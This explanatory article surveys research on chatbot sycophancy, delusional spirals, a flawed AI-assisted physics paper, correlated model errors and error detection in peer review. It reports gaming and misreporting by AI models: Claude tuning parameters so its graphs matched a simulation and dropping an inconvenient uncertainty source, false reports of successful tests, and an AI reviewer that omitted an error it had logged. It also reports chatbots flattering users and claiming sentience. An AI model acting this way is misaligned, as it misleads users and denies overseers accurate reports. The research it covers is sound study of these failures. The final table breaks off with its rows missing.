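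With both remedies together, false certainty still rose above the baseline once the rate reached 0.2. Truthful chatbots misled forewarned users more often than fabricating ones did, and Chandra and colleagues suspect this is because a selection of true facts leaves fewer signs of bias. Brooks had some warning too. He asked ChatGPT whether it realised what a "hype man" it had become, and he continued the conversation after it agreed.

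The model leaves out every source except the chatbot, so its user can't check a claim with a mathematician. The unwarned user is also ideal only in a narrow sense, because they calculate perfectly but have a false belief about how the chatbot picks its facts. The simulation shows that sycophancy could produce a case like Brooks's without any lapse in logic, but it doesn't show that this is what happened to Brooks.

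### Testing the effect on people

In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) tested something close to the truthful but selective chatbot on 557 online participants. Each participant had to work out the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6, which was that all three numbers are even. In each of three rounds, they saw a sequence, guessed the rule and rated how likely their guess was to be right. The first sequence was always 2-4-6, and a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 supplied the other two.

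Many people guess that the numbers go up by two. The sequence 8-10-12 fits both that guess and the real rule, so it can't separate them. The sequence 2-8-14 also follows the real rule, but shows that the guess is wrong. Batista and Griffiths varied how the chatbot chose its examples:

| How the chatbot chose examples | Found the rule | Average change in confidence (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
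| From a list of random even numbers, whatever the guess | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Default behaviour, with no instructions on choosing | 5.9% | +5.4 |

People who used the default chatbot became slightly more confident, but almost all of them were wrong about the rule. In a fifth group, the chatbot was told to praise participants but not which examples to show, and 11.8% of participants found the rule. That is no worse than the default group, which suggests that the choice of examples mattered more here than the praise.

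The evidence for some of these differences is weaker than for others. Batista and Griffiths had predicted that people shown examples that fit their guess would do worse than people shown examples that contradicted it, but the difference (8.4% against 14.1%) was not statistically significant (p = 0.143). People using the default chatbot also did worse than those shown contradicting examples, but that difference was only just significant in a one-sided test (p = 0.043). The gap between the default chatbot and random examples was much larger, at 23.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 13.2 to 34.0), although the researchers had not planned that comparison.

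More people also dropped out of the random-example group, where 16.1% never gave a final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of those whose examples fitted their guess. If the most confused participants left, the group's results would look better than they should. But even if the same 16.1% were missing from the discovery figures and none of them would have found the rule, the discovery rate would fall only from 29.5% to about 25%, still four times the default group's. The bigger doubt is whether results from a five-minute number game with nothing at stake apply to someone who believes for three weeks that they can break the world's encryption.

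Batista and Griffiths also prove that this kind of help teaches people nothing on average. For example, a user who is 70% sure of rule A and 30% sure of rule B proposes A 70% of the time. If the chatbot generates each example as though the proposed rule were correct, the user sees examples at exactly the rates they already expected. Averaged over many users, confidence in A stays at 70%, but each user drifts towards certainty about one rule or the other. This fits the extreme case in Chandra and colleagues' simulation, where users started at 50% and half of them became certain of the falsehood.

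### What the chat logs of 19 users have in common

Other people have had conversations like Brooks's. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots. A language model labelled the messages, and it matched the majority of human raters on 77.9% of a sample of 560 labels.

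More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic by this measure, and 37.5% attributed grand significance to the user or their ideas. The researchers often saw a chatbot rephrase and extend what a user had said, then tell the user that they were unique and that their idea had enormous implications. Nine of the 19 logs included pseudoscientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel, and nine included discussions of whether the AI was sentient. In the three messages after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was about seven times as likely as usual to express it too.

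When the chatbot claimed to be sentient, the rest of the conversation tended to be more than 50% longer. The claims may not have caused this, because users who were already absorbed may have both prompted them and stayed longer. The median length of the 4,761 conversations was 14 messages. A spiral can therefore run through hundreds of short chats, so opening a new one doesn't necessarily end it.

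The participants were volunteers, many of them from a support group that Brooks helps to run, and the study had no comparison group of people who came to no harm. It therefore can't show how common these spirals are or how much of the same flattery other users receive without harm. GPT-4o, the model Brooks used, accounted for 81% of the chats.

### What has improved in newer models

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested whether newer models behave better by replaying passages from 18 of these users' logs and having each model write the next reply. GPT-4o showed delusional behaviour, such as endorsing an implausible belief or claiming to be sentient, in 50.3% of its replies, compared with 15.6% for GPT-5.4. The researchers chose harmful passages, so these figures don't show how often the behaviour occurs in everyday use.

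Progress has been uneven. GPT-4 Turbo, which is older than GPT-4o, scored 32.3%, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 64.1%. Long conversations were still a problem for GPT-5.4, whose rate rose by roughly four percentage points for every 100 earlier messages in its context.

A study by researchers in New York and London found that longer conversations had the opposite effect on some models. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety*, the researchers invented a user who believed that reality was a computer simulation, and ran the conversation for 116 turns. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 became more cautious as it went on, while GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro did worst. The studies used different models and material, and a model may have more reason for caution with an invented user who has clear psychiatric symptoms than with a real one who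 is excited about mathematics.

Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, sent fifteen models the same 30 messages, one a day, from a simulated user developing psychosis. Anthropic's three Claude 4.5 models began treating the messages as a possible mental health problem within six days. Two GPT-5.1 models took 7 and 14 days, and never advised the user to step away from the chatbot. Four models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, never recognised the problem. However, Sterna and colleagues think the fastest model, Claude Haiku 4.5, treated the user as ill and withdrew too early. Each model had only one conversation, so repeating the test might change the order.

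These tests mostly credit a model for detecting that a person is unwell or for refusing to join in a delusion. Detecting a mistake by a calm, healthy user is a different skill. The default chatbot in the number game ran on GPT-5.1, a newer model than the one Brooks used, yet it still showed people examples that did not disprove their wrong guesses.

### Asking a fresh model and finding a test

People who suspect that an assistant has misled them often hear that they should put the idea to a fresh model without saying whose it is, and find a prediction that could prove the idea wrong.

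Asking a fresh model worked for Brooks on the second attempt. He changed the wording and opened a new chat at the same time, so his case doesn't show how much each one helped, but both precautions make sense. ChatGPT's memory feature, on by default, brings details from earlier conversations into later ones, so a new chat is only a fresh start if the user switches memory off or uses another account. Presenting the idea as a stranger's work avoids inviting praise. It also helps to decide beforehand how much weight to give the answer, because it is tempting to take bad news back to the first assistant for a rebuttal, as Brooks did with bad news from his brother.

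Praise from a fresh model should count for less than criticism. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a model approves of 95% of sound ideas and 80% of unsound ones. Its approval multiplies the odds that an idea is sound by only about 1.2, while its rejection divides them by 4. Any model that leans towards agreement will have the same kind of imbalance.

Gemini correctly rejected Brooks's theory, but it worked from a description and found the theory implausible without locating a faulty step. That was enough to reject a theory that was supposed to power a levitation machine. Judging by plausibility would be much less useful for catching a subtle mistake in work that looks respectable, and fresh models failed to find the error in one flawed physics paper. A model that judges only by plausibility could also reject a rare genuine discovery.

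A test against the world can be far stronger evidence than another opinion. When the user's confidence had reached 99.2%, one more unfavourable fact of the usual strength would lower it only to 98.9%. A test result 1,000 times as likely if the theory is false as if it is true would lower it to about 11%.

Some good work makes no new prediction. A simpler explanation of known results can be valuable, and a mathematical proof needs a different kind of check. An idea without a test therefore calls for caution but may still be right. When there is a test, its result must come from a source other than the assistant. Tao warns that a language model asked for code to verify something will often "just cheat", and Brooks had already received false reports of successful tests.

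His central claim was easy to test without mathematics. A friend could have encrypted a sentence with standard software and kept the original private. Brooks could then have run ChatGPT's program on the encrypted version and sent the friend whatever came out.

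## A flawed physics paper that passed AI checks and peer review

Allan Brooks had no training in mathematics, and no expert had checked his theory before he came to believe it. In late 2025, a shared error got past much stronger checks. Stephen Hsu, a professor of theoretical physics at Michigan State University, published a paper in *Physics Letters B* whose main idea came from OpenAI's GPT-5. Hsu had supervised the work, several AI models had searched it for mistakes, and the journal had sent it to reviewers. That December, the physicist Jonathan Oppenheim showed that the paper's central test does not test what it was meant to.

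### How the models proposed and checked the idea

Hsu often tests AI models by asking about his own papers, because he can tell when an answer is wrong. One of these, from 2014, dealt with possible changes to quantum mechanics. Hsu asked GPT-5 to compare older studies of such changes with work in quantum field theory, which combines quantum mechanics with relativity. The reply included a new way to test the changes, and Hsu reports in *Theoretical Physics with Generative AI* that its equations form the core of the published paper. In *AI's First Physics Paper*, another physicist, Nirmalya Kajuri, points out that Hsu's question had already steered GPT-5 towards the right kind of mathematics, but thinks that deriving a test from it was a clever and apparently new idea.

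To develop the idea, Hsu had one model propose a step and another look for mistakes. The first model then revised its work and the second checked it again. On his podcast, Hsu read out a simple version of the checking prompt. It describes the second model as a world-class theoretical physicist and instructs it to review every equation and step of reasoning, then summarise the problems. The main models were GPT-5, Gemini and Qwen-Max, which also did calculations and helped write the paper. According to The Decoder's *Physicist Steve Hsu publishes research built around a core idea*, Hsu also used DeepSeek V3.1 and Grok-4 for the final rounds of checking.

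There was some reason to trust this procedure. A UCLA team had used a similar one, with prompts several pages long, to reach gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad problems. In Hsu's experience, the procedure removes many calculation errors and some deeper confusions. But researchers, unlike Olympiad contestants, also have to choose the right question, and Hsu had prompted the checker to look for faults in the steps.

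At one stage the models recommended using axiomatic quantum field theory, which is outside Hsu's area. He learned enough about it to conclude that the suggestion was wrong. He considers such suggestions especially risky because few people know both fields well enough to judge them. The Decoder quotes his warning that non-experts who use AI in frontier research will probably produce "large volumes of subtly incorrect output".

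The journal's reviewers also seem to have engaged with the paper's substance. The podcast's chapter list describes one of the paper's examples as a "referee-driven test case", so a reviewer probably asked for it.

### What the test was meant to detect

In quantum mechanics, a system's state contains everything there is to know about it, and a mathematical object called the Hamiltonian determines how the state changes over time. In the standard theory, the Hamiltonian doesn't depend on the state. This makes the theory linear, meaning that the sum of two solutions to its main equation is also a solution. In the 1980s the physicist Steven Weinberg explored theories in which the Hamiltonian does depend on the state, to find out whether nature is exactly linear or only very nearly linear.

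Relativity restricts the form such a nonlinear theory can take. Observers moving at different speeds disagree about which distant events happen at the same time, so there is no single correct way to slice spacetime into successive moments. Physicists call each way of slicing it a foliation. A theory that respects relativity must give the same predictions for every foliation, a property called covariance.

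GPT-5 proposed using an approach that Sin-Itiro Tomonaga and Julian Schwinger had developed, in which the present can move forward a little in one place before it moves forward in another. Take two places, say Paris and Tokyo, and steps so short that light has no time to travel between them. Moving the present forward in Paris and then in Tokyo should give the same state as doing it in the opposite order. In symbols,

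[δ/δσ(x), δ/δσ(y)] |Ψ⟩ = 0

Here |Ψ⟩ is the state, δ/δσ(x) stands for a small step forward at place x, and the square brackets mean the result of one order minus the result of the other.

In the paper, Hsu worked out what this condition requires when the Hamiltonian depends on the state. The order of operations in Tokyo and Paris can then matter in two ways. The operations may interfere with each other, as they can in some linear theories. An operation in Tokyo also changes the state, which may alter the Hamiltonian in Paris. A theory generally satisfies the condition only if both effects vanish. Hsu concluded that nonlinear theories violate the condition and therefore conflict with relativity.

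### Oppenheim's objection

Oppenheim (2025), in *Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics and Artificial Intelligence*, compared six Hamiltonians, three linear and three nonlinear. In each group one was local, meaning that what happens at a point depends only on conditions at that point. The other two were nonlocal, so conditions elsewhere also entered directly. The criterion gave these results:

| | Linear | Nonlinear |
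|---|---|---|
| Local | Passes | Passes |
| Nonlocal | Fails | Fails |

Both linear and nonlinear Hamiltonians pass if they are local and fail if they are nonlocal.

The local nonlinear case matters most because Weinberg's original proposal was of that kind, and Nicolas Gisin and Joseph Polchinski had shown about 35 years earlier that his proposal would allow signals to travel faster than light. Oppenheim illustrates the problem with two entangled particles, one held by Alice and the other by a distant Bob. A detector finds each particle's spin to be either up or down. If Alice and Bob measure along the same axis, they always get opposite results, but each is equally likely to get up or down. If up counts as +1 and down as −1, the average spin of Bob's particle is zero.

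Suppose Bob's Hamiltonian contains a nonlinear term whose strength is proportional to that average. While the average is zero, the term does nothing. If Alice measures her particle and finds it up, Bob's must be down, so its average jumps from 0 to −1 and the term switches on. Alice has instantly changed the law that governs Bob's particle, however far away it is. In standard quantum mechanics she can't do this, because Bob's Hamiltonian doesn't depend on the state.

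In this simplest version Bob wouldn't notice, because a spin that points exactly along the term's axis stays where it is. But if Alice tilts her detector by 45 degrees, Bob's spin ends up tilted in one of two opposite directions, depending on her result, and the term makes it rotate around the axis. The two possible spins rotate in opposite directions, so after a quarter turn both lean towards the same side. A detector pointing to that side would read "up" about 85% of the time, whichever result Alice got, compared with 50% if she had measured nothing. With enough pairs of particles, Bob could work out, before any light from Alice could reach him, whether she had made her measurements.

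The criterion can't reveal this problem because it only compares small steps forward in two places. It doesn't cover a measurement on one half of an entangled pair, which causes the problem.

Hsu's paper applied the criterion to a theory like Weinberg's, and the theory satisfied it, provided that distant operations don't interfere with each other. The correct answer for this case was already established, so it was an outside check that could have revealed the error. But Hsu discounted the result, arguing that nonlinear evolution would itself make distant operations interfere, so the theory would fail after all. Kajuri found this argument inconclusive, and Oppenheim called it unwarranted.

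Even a sceptical expert could overlook the flaw. Oppenheim first criticised the paper in his blog post *We are in the era of Science Slop* (superposer, 2025), mainly because physicists had answered its question decades earlier. On 7 December, after a closer look, he added that the paper's criterion tested for the wrong property.

### Hsu's reply and a second critic

Hsu replied in a comment under the superposer post, pointing to a nonlinear theory that David Kaplan and Surjeet Rajendran had designed to avoid faster-than-light signals. That theory fails the criterion, and Hsu suggested that the new conditions might be "more powerful than you think". He also argued that the question deserved a closer look because physicists still propose such theories. However, Kaplan and Rajendran's theory is nonlocal, so Oppenheim's explanation also predicts that it fails. Hsu's comment doesn't address the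 local theory that passes.

Kajuri makes a stronger case for the criterion. In Kaplan and Rajendran's theory, the nonlocality lies in how the Hamiltonian depends on the state, so a conflict with relativity is hard to see. A test that exposes this conflict could be useful even if Weinberg's theory passes it, though that would be a narrower result than the paper announced.

Kajuri also pointed to a result from the 1990s, in which Charles Torre and Madhavan Varadarajan showed that Tomonaga and Schwinger's approach breaks down even for very simple fields. Hsu answered this objection directly, saying that the result concerns evolution between widely separated moments, while the criterion concerns tiny steps.

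In February 2026 a second critic, Diósi (2026), argued in *Comment on "Relativistic covariance and nonlinear quantum mechanics"* that the paper's conclusion is the opposite of the truth. He accepts that comparing the two orders is a proper test of covariance, but shows that local nonlinear theories pass it. Such a theory could fail only if a step in Tokyo changed the average that the Hamiltonian in Paris depends on. In a local theory the two operations don't interfere, so that average stays the same and the order makes no difference.

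Diósi also found mistakes in the individual steps. According to his comment, the paper has a standard transformation the wrong way round. It also moves both the state and the fields forward with the same transformation, which would keep the averages constant. Hsu had prompted the models to look for this kind of mistake, but the checks missed these errors in the mathematics as well as the error about what the criterion tests.

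Diósi also gave semiclassical gravity as a counterexample. This theory treats matter as quantum and gravity as classical, and it uses a local nonlinear equation of this type. If Hsu were right, that equation could not be consistent.

Oppenheim and Diósi agree that local nonlinear theories satisfy the criterion. Oppenheim says these theories still violate relativity because Alice can affect Bob instantly. But Diósi says they remain covariant, even though they allow faster-than-light signals, because their equation gives the same result for every foliation. On his view, a theory can be covariant without respecting causality.

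The signals also depend on how a measurement changes the state. In the example with Alice and Bob, Alice's measurement changes it everywhere at once. Fedida and Kent (2026), in *A relativistic gravitisation of quantum theory?*, propose a nonlinear theory in which a measurement changes the state only in places that light from it could have reached, and they argue that this theory doesn't allow faster-than-light signaling. They also say that Oppenheim and Diósi rebutted Hsu's analysis. The critics still disagree about whether a nonlinear theory can be compatible with relativity, but they all reject the paper's argument that it can't.

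### What newer models made of the paper

Oppenheim also asked three leading models of the time, GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, to review Hsu's paper. None found the flaw until he prompted them explicitly. GPT-5.1 then called his challenge "exactly the right one". Gemini praised the paper as a breakthrough until Oppenheim mentioned the earlier work, but GPT-5.1 noticed without help that Hsu's paper contributed nothing new.

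A model's agreement with a correct objection is weak evidence of understanding, because a sycophantic model may also agree with a wrong one. A better test would also give the models false objections to sound papers and count how often they agreed. Oppenheim describes a similar experience with a paper in *Nature* on whether classical gravity can entangle particles. He told a model that the paper contained at least two significant mistakes, but it couldn't find them. When he gave it a critique he had helped write, it agreed that the paper was fatally flawed.

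The trials were informal, and Oppenheim doesn't report how many times he asked each model. The models are now a year old, so current ones may do better. Still, they missed the same flaw even though they were newer than the models Hsu had used and had taken no part in the work.

The Decoder reports that Hsu has suggested asking the checking models more specific questions and requiring them to cite technical papers. Here it might have helped to ask how the criterion handles the example that Gisin and Polchinski used against Weinberg, but someone has to think of that question. Hsu knew of their work and described it on the podcast as a famous follow-up to Weinberg's.

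### Why models tend to miss the same errors

A procedure like Hsu's can remove most of the errors in a draft and still leave the shared ones. Suppose a draft contains 20 errors. Each time the checking model reads the draft, it has an even chance of finding each of 18 of them, but it can't recognise the other two. If the first model corrects whatever the checker finds, then after five rounds fewer than one of the 18 will remain on average, along with both of the others. The errors that the checker can't recognise will have gone from a tenth of the total to nearly 80%. Kajuri describes the procedure as ending when the models agree, but by then their agreement gives little information about the errors that are left.

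Switching to a different model helps only if it can detect errors that the first one can't. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, by Elliot Kim and colleagues, compared 71 models' answers to a public set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Choosing at random among the three wrong options would have produced a match a third of the time. On another set, where most questions had ten options, the study compared 349 models. When two of them were both wrong, their answers matched 42% of the time on average, compared with about 13% by chance.

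Unlike φ, the match rate covers only cases where both checkers are wrong. A user can tell that something is wrong when their answers differ, but matching wrong answers look like confirmation.

The comparison with chance probably overstates how alike the models are. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, and people would choose those more often too. A mistake in the answer key would also make models that were right appear to share an error. Choosing an answer from a list is also very different from reviewing a physics paper.

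The study also gives some guidance on choosing a second model. On the first set of questions, two models from the same company matched only about two percentage points more often than two from different companies, after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. Accuracy made a bigger difference. The researchers' estimates imply a match rate of about 74% for two models from different companies that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average, compared with 60% for two average ones. Models from different companies can also share nearly all their errors. One model from Google and one from the firm Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

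Kim and colleagues then used models as judges, treating each judge's answers as the key for marking the other models. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked the wrong answers they shared as correct. This effect was especially strong for models from the judge's own company. The judges also underrated more accurate models, because they marked right answers wrong on questions they had got wrong themselves. Kim and colleagues also summarise a paper from the same year by Goel and colleagues, which likewise found that AI judges favour models similar to themselves and that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues used a different measure of similarity, which adjusts for accuracy and accounts for the probability each model gives to every option.

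In the study by Shi and colleagues, a model's errors overlapped less with people's than with another model's, which suggests a person is the better second checker. To measure the benefit, the researchers imagined a referee who always picks the right answer if either checker has it. This referee would be right 75% of the time with two models and 78% to 79% of the time with a person and a model.

That advantage is modest, and real referees are far from perfect. The researchers tried to decide automatically whether to trust the model or the people on each question, using signals such as how confident each was. They tested 260 setups, and even the best rule for each was on average 0.3 percentage points less accurate than always trusting the better of the two.

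Showing people several answers did not solve the problem either. When the model's preferred answer was wrong but the right one was also on its list, people choosing from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time on a test about deception and 16% on a test about values. Disagreement between checkers is therefore a useful warning, but someone still has to find out who is right.

### Two projects with closer supervision

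In December 2025, Matthew Schwartz, a physicist at Harvard, supervised Claude Opus 4.5 through a calculation about the spray of particles produced when electrons and positrons collide. The usual approximations break down at one point in the predicted pattern, and the aim was to correct the prediction there. Schwartz chose this problem because he was confident that he could do the calculation himself.

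Within three days Claude had written a professional-looking 20-page draft, with graphs in which the theory matched a computer simulation. When Schwartz read it closely, he found that Claude had been adjusting parameters to make the graphs match. In a later graph meant to show the prediction's uncertainty, Claude had left out one source of uncertainty because it looked too large, then smoothed the curve. The simulation could have been a good outside check, but Claude controlled the comparison.

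A more serious mistake was in the formula that all the later results depended on. Claude had copied part of it from a different physical system without adapting it. The formula looked natural, and Schwartz didn't notice the problem at first. He took hours to confirm it, but Claude then corrected it after a brief instruction to rederive that part from first principles.

Schwartz also had GPT and Gemini check Claude's calculations. The models caught some of each other's errors, and GPT solved a difficult integral that Claude couldn't. Schwartz treated agreement among all three as a good sign, but he still found a few places where they had all missed the same terms. None of them seemed able to correctly apply one standard method for removing infinities.

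Schwartz had more success with tests that are routine in his field, such as checking that a prediction doesn't depend on an arbitrary choice of energy scale and that it reduces to known results in simpler cases. Each test exposed mistakes in the equations or the code. Claude could run each one in about five minutes once he had named it, but it hadn't been able to identify which ones were needed.

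Hsu is an expert too, so expertise alone doesn't explain why the two projects turned out differently. Schwartz had picked a well-defined problem with established methods, which gave him many tests with known answers. Hsu was proposing a new criterion and had fewer tests available, though Weinberg's theory was one of them. Schwartz is confident that the final paper is correct, but he can't tell from the mistakes he found how many he missed.

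Charles Young, of the SLAC National Accelerator Laboratory in California, had no such tests during a long dialogue with Claude in April 2026. They were designing a particle detector for the FCC-ee, a proposed collider in a 91-kilometre tunnel near Geneva. *Considerations for an Integrated Detector Design at FCC-ee* (Young, 2026) describes how Claude suggested a complete design, which Young then questioned part by part. When he asked how thick one cooling vessel was, he learned that its walls would spoil the precision that had made Claude choose that type of instrument. Another question exposed circular reasoning in the plan for monitoring the collision rate, which used the same events to make the measurement and to check it.

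Claude rarely raised concerns about anything Young hadn't asked about, and rarely defended a choice he challenged. Young concluded that Claude tends to share "the questioner's blind spots", while a second human expert would bring different ones. But he had no human partner to compare it with.

Claude sometimes had the knowledge that its answers left out. When Young asked why electrons spread out so little in argon gas, Claude omitted an important effect, then explained it correctly as soon as he named it.

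The conversation grew too long for the platform and became inaccessible, so Young edited the report with AI help in a separate session. The editing turned up inconsistent numbers, unsupported quantitative claims, and arguments that failed under closer examination. Starting a new session may have helped, but reading the design as a finished document instead of one answer at a time may have helped too.

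This kind of editing can find contradictions in a text, but it can't show that consistent numbers are right. Young's figures come from rough calculations and published data, and he says several of the conclusions still need a full simulation of the detector.

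## How many planted errors independent reviewers find

The reviewers at *Physics Letters B* missed the flaw in Hsu's paper, but one case doesn't show how often reviewers miss errors. Researchers at medical journals have measured this with planted errors since the 1990s.

### The human baseline from medical journals

Godlee and colleagues (1998) took a paper that a general medical journal had already accepted, added eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who returned a report commented on an average of two of them. One group of reviewers didn't know they were in an experiment, but results did not differ significantly between groups.

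A later trial at the BMJ involved 607 reviewers and three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or 29% to 33% (Schroter, Black and colleagues, *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, 2008).

The trial's main purpose was to test training. After the first paper, one group of reviewers attended a one-day workshop, another received a package to study at home, and the rest got no training. *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004) reports that on the second paper, reviewers found an average of 3.14 major errors with the package, 2.96 with the workshop and 2.13 with no training. Training therefore helped reviewers find about one more of the nine errors. On the third paper, about six months after the training, the difference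 was smaller and no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for earlier performance. Cochrane, which assesses medical evidence, reviewed ten studies and similarly concluded that training may slightly improve error detection.

These papers deserved rejection, and some reviewers may have stopped looking once they had found enough errors to recommend it. The 30% figure could understate what a determined reviewer would find. But there is little sign that reviewers do better with flaws nobody planted. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a set of randomised trials.

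Reviewers also found some errors much more often than others. The error BMJ reviewers found most often was biased randomisation, a flaw in how a trial assigns patients to treatments. Over 60% of reviewers who recommended rejecting a paper noticed it, compared with under 40% of the other reviewers.

### Checking published studies with and without AI

The medical reviewers had only a manuscript. *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which people also had the data and code, with varying amounts of help from AI. At seven events in 2024, 288 researchers checked social science studies from leading journals. The studies contained real coding errors, such as wrongly merged datasets, which the organisers had found earlier but not disclosed.

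At each event, the organisers randomly assigned people to teams, usually of three, grouping them by the software they used and whether they attended in person. They then randomly assigned each team to one of three conditions. Human-only teams could not use AI. AI-assisted teams could use ChatGPT however they liked. AI-led teams had to do everything through ChatGPT and had promised not to read the article, the code or the data themselves. Teams had seven hours to reproduce a few chosen results, look for errors and suggest further tests.

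| | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 33 | 35 | 35 |
| Reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Average time to reproduce (minutes) | 82 | 93 | 180 |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |

The human-only teams found more than twice as many major errors (those that could have affected the study's claims) as the AI-assisted teams. The difference was 1.02 major errors per team after adjusting for team size, skills and event (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 1.74).

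Teams reproduced a result by running the study's original code and getting the published numbers. Code with a mistake gives the same wrong number every time, so a team could reproduce a study perfectly and learn nothing about its errors, as happened when the gym's assistant reran its calculation. On average, teams missed about 85% of the known errors, although most teams had reproduced the results.

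The evidence that AI assistance makes people miss errors is weaker than the table suggests. The share of known errors missed was only about 4 percentage points higher for AI-assisted teams than for human-only teams, and the difference was not statistically significant. The human-only advantage on major errors was also greatest among teams using the statistics program Stata, which ChatGPT's built-in Python environment was not designed to run. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that people with an AI may also have felt less responsible for the result. All participants became co-authors however well they did, so they had little to gain from a thorough search.

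The AI-led condition is the most dated because its teams used GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Brodeur and colleagues describe the result as a lower bound on what AI can do. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) had newer agents rewrite the analysis code for 48 social science papers that people had already verified as reproducible. With the three best agents, the new estimates had the same sign as the originals over 85% of the time and fell within the 95% confidence intervals over 70% of the time. Writing new code is harder than rerunning the old code, but it is a better check because a disagreement between the two versions can expose a mistake in either one. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues tested Claude Code and Codex on 221 tasks, including some from studies that nobody could reproduce because data were missing.

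The 37% figure is therefore out of date as a measure of what AI can reproduce. It is less clear whether people working without AI still find more major errors than people working with it, because the newer studies measure how well agents reproduce results, and nobody seems to have repeated the three-way comparison with current models.

### What AI reviewers find

Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, planted errors in papers from eight fields, including genomics, econometrics and pure mathematics, and measured how many of the errors AI reviewers caught. The open-source system OpenAIReview, running on GPT-5.5, did best, catching 71.6% of the planted errors in a set of 24 papers (95% confidence interval 66% to 77%). It reads a paper one passage at a time and compares each passage with its neighbours and with a running summary of definitions, equations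 and claims. GPT-5.5 caught 59.8% with a single prompt to review the whole paper.

The system was best at catching errors in experimental design or analysis (85%) and false claims (83%), followed by faulty reasoning (70%). It caught only 47% of small changes to the mathematics, such as a flipped sign or an altered index. These rates may understate what current models can catch, because the researchers ran every model without its extended reasoning mode and newer models are now available.

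No human took this test, and results for AI reviewers vary just as widely from one set of errors to another, so we can't conclude that AI reviewers are more than twice as good as the BMJ's. *ProReviewer* (2026) tested several systems on 115 papers that each had one planted error in a finding, result or conclusion, and the best system caught 27% of the errors. In some of the failures, the system had noted the error in its working log but left it out of the final review.

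The detection rate also depends on the reviewer's instructions. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) tested two older models on 145 errors. The detection rate was 12.1% with an ordinary request for a review and 22.2% with a prompt that emphasised verification. With the ordinary prompt, neither model noticed any reversed trends, where the text describes a rise as a fall or a fall as a rise.

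Nguyen and colleagues also compared the comments of three AI systems with those of human reviewers on 70 machine-learning papers. In each paper, both groups flagged about 7 of the same paragraphs, the AI systems alone flagged about 15 more, and the humans alone flagged about 9. Human reviewers wrote 39% of all the comments but 80% of those about the paper as a whole, such as whether the idea was new. AI systems wrote 61% of all the comments and only slightly more of those on experiments (68%) and formal mathematics (65%).

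That might give human reviewers an advantage in finding shared errors, because a pair that asks the wrong question is mistaken about the whole project. The physics paper's criterion, which tested for the wrong property, was a mistake of this kind. But many of the human comments in this category were about novelty, so the comparison doesn't show that people are good at spotting a wrong question.

It also doesn't show how many of the comments were right. When Nguyen and colleagues put OpenAIReview online with Claude Opus 4.6, users liked 407 comments and disliked 283. The most common reason for a dislike, at 39%, was that the comment described a problem that didn't exist. Users voted on only 2.5% of comments, so these figures may not reflect what most users thought. Still, an author who has dismissed ten doubtful objections may dismiss the eleventh too quickly.

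### Why planted errors may be easier to find

A planted error usually conflicts with the rest of the paper. If someone changes a plus to a minus in one equation, the next equation still follows from the original, and a careful reader can notice the mismatch. Such conflicts were more likely in Nguyen and colleagues' benchmark because a model discarded proposed errors that looked like typing mistakes, such as an altered number that nothing later in the paper used.

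When a human and an AI both believe a mistake, they write everything else to agree with it. A reader comparing passages of the gym's report would find nothing wrong, because every figure treats the false zeros as real. *Catch It Where It Happens* (2026) proposes lightweight automatic checks on a model's reasoning as it works, but acknowledges that they have the same limit and can't establish whether a solution addresses the intended problem or starts from valid premises.

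Many shared errors are also omissions, such as nobody asking about the zeros. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested whether people and six AI models could find flaws in a written chain of reasoning. Missing steps were the hardest kind of flaw for both to find, and the models were inconsistent at noticing them from one attempt to the next.

In the AI benchmark, one model wrote the errors and others looked for them. Nguyen and colleagues warn that models may treat similar things as mistakes. If so, the benchmark would contain too many errors that models detect easily and too few that only an expert would recognise.

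Studies of real errors also tentatively suggest that reviewers find them less often than planted ones. Brodeur and colleagues' teams found about 15% of the known coding errors, and medical reviewers found a fifth of the real reporting deficiencies, compared with 25% to 33% of planted flaws in the medical experiments. The tasks were too different for the gap to prove much, since coding errors may be harder to find than flaws in the design of a clinical trial.

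### What extra reviewers add

Suppose each reviewer has a 30% chance of finding any given error. If three reviewers work independently, the chance that all three miss a given error is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%, so together they find about 66% of errors. Ten independent reviewers would find about 97%.

Real reviewers tend to find the same errors because some errors are easier to find than others. Suppose half of the errors are easy, with a 55% chance that any one reviewer finds each of them, and half are hard, with a 5% chance. Each reviewer still finds 30% on average. But three reviewers together find 91% of the easy errors and 14% of the hard ones, or 53% overall. Ten reviewers find 70%, and nearly everything they miss is hard.

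| Number of reviewers | Errors found if all are equally hard | Errors found if half are easy and half are hard |
|---|---|---|
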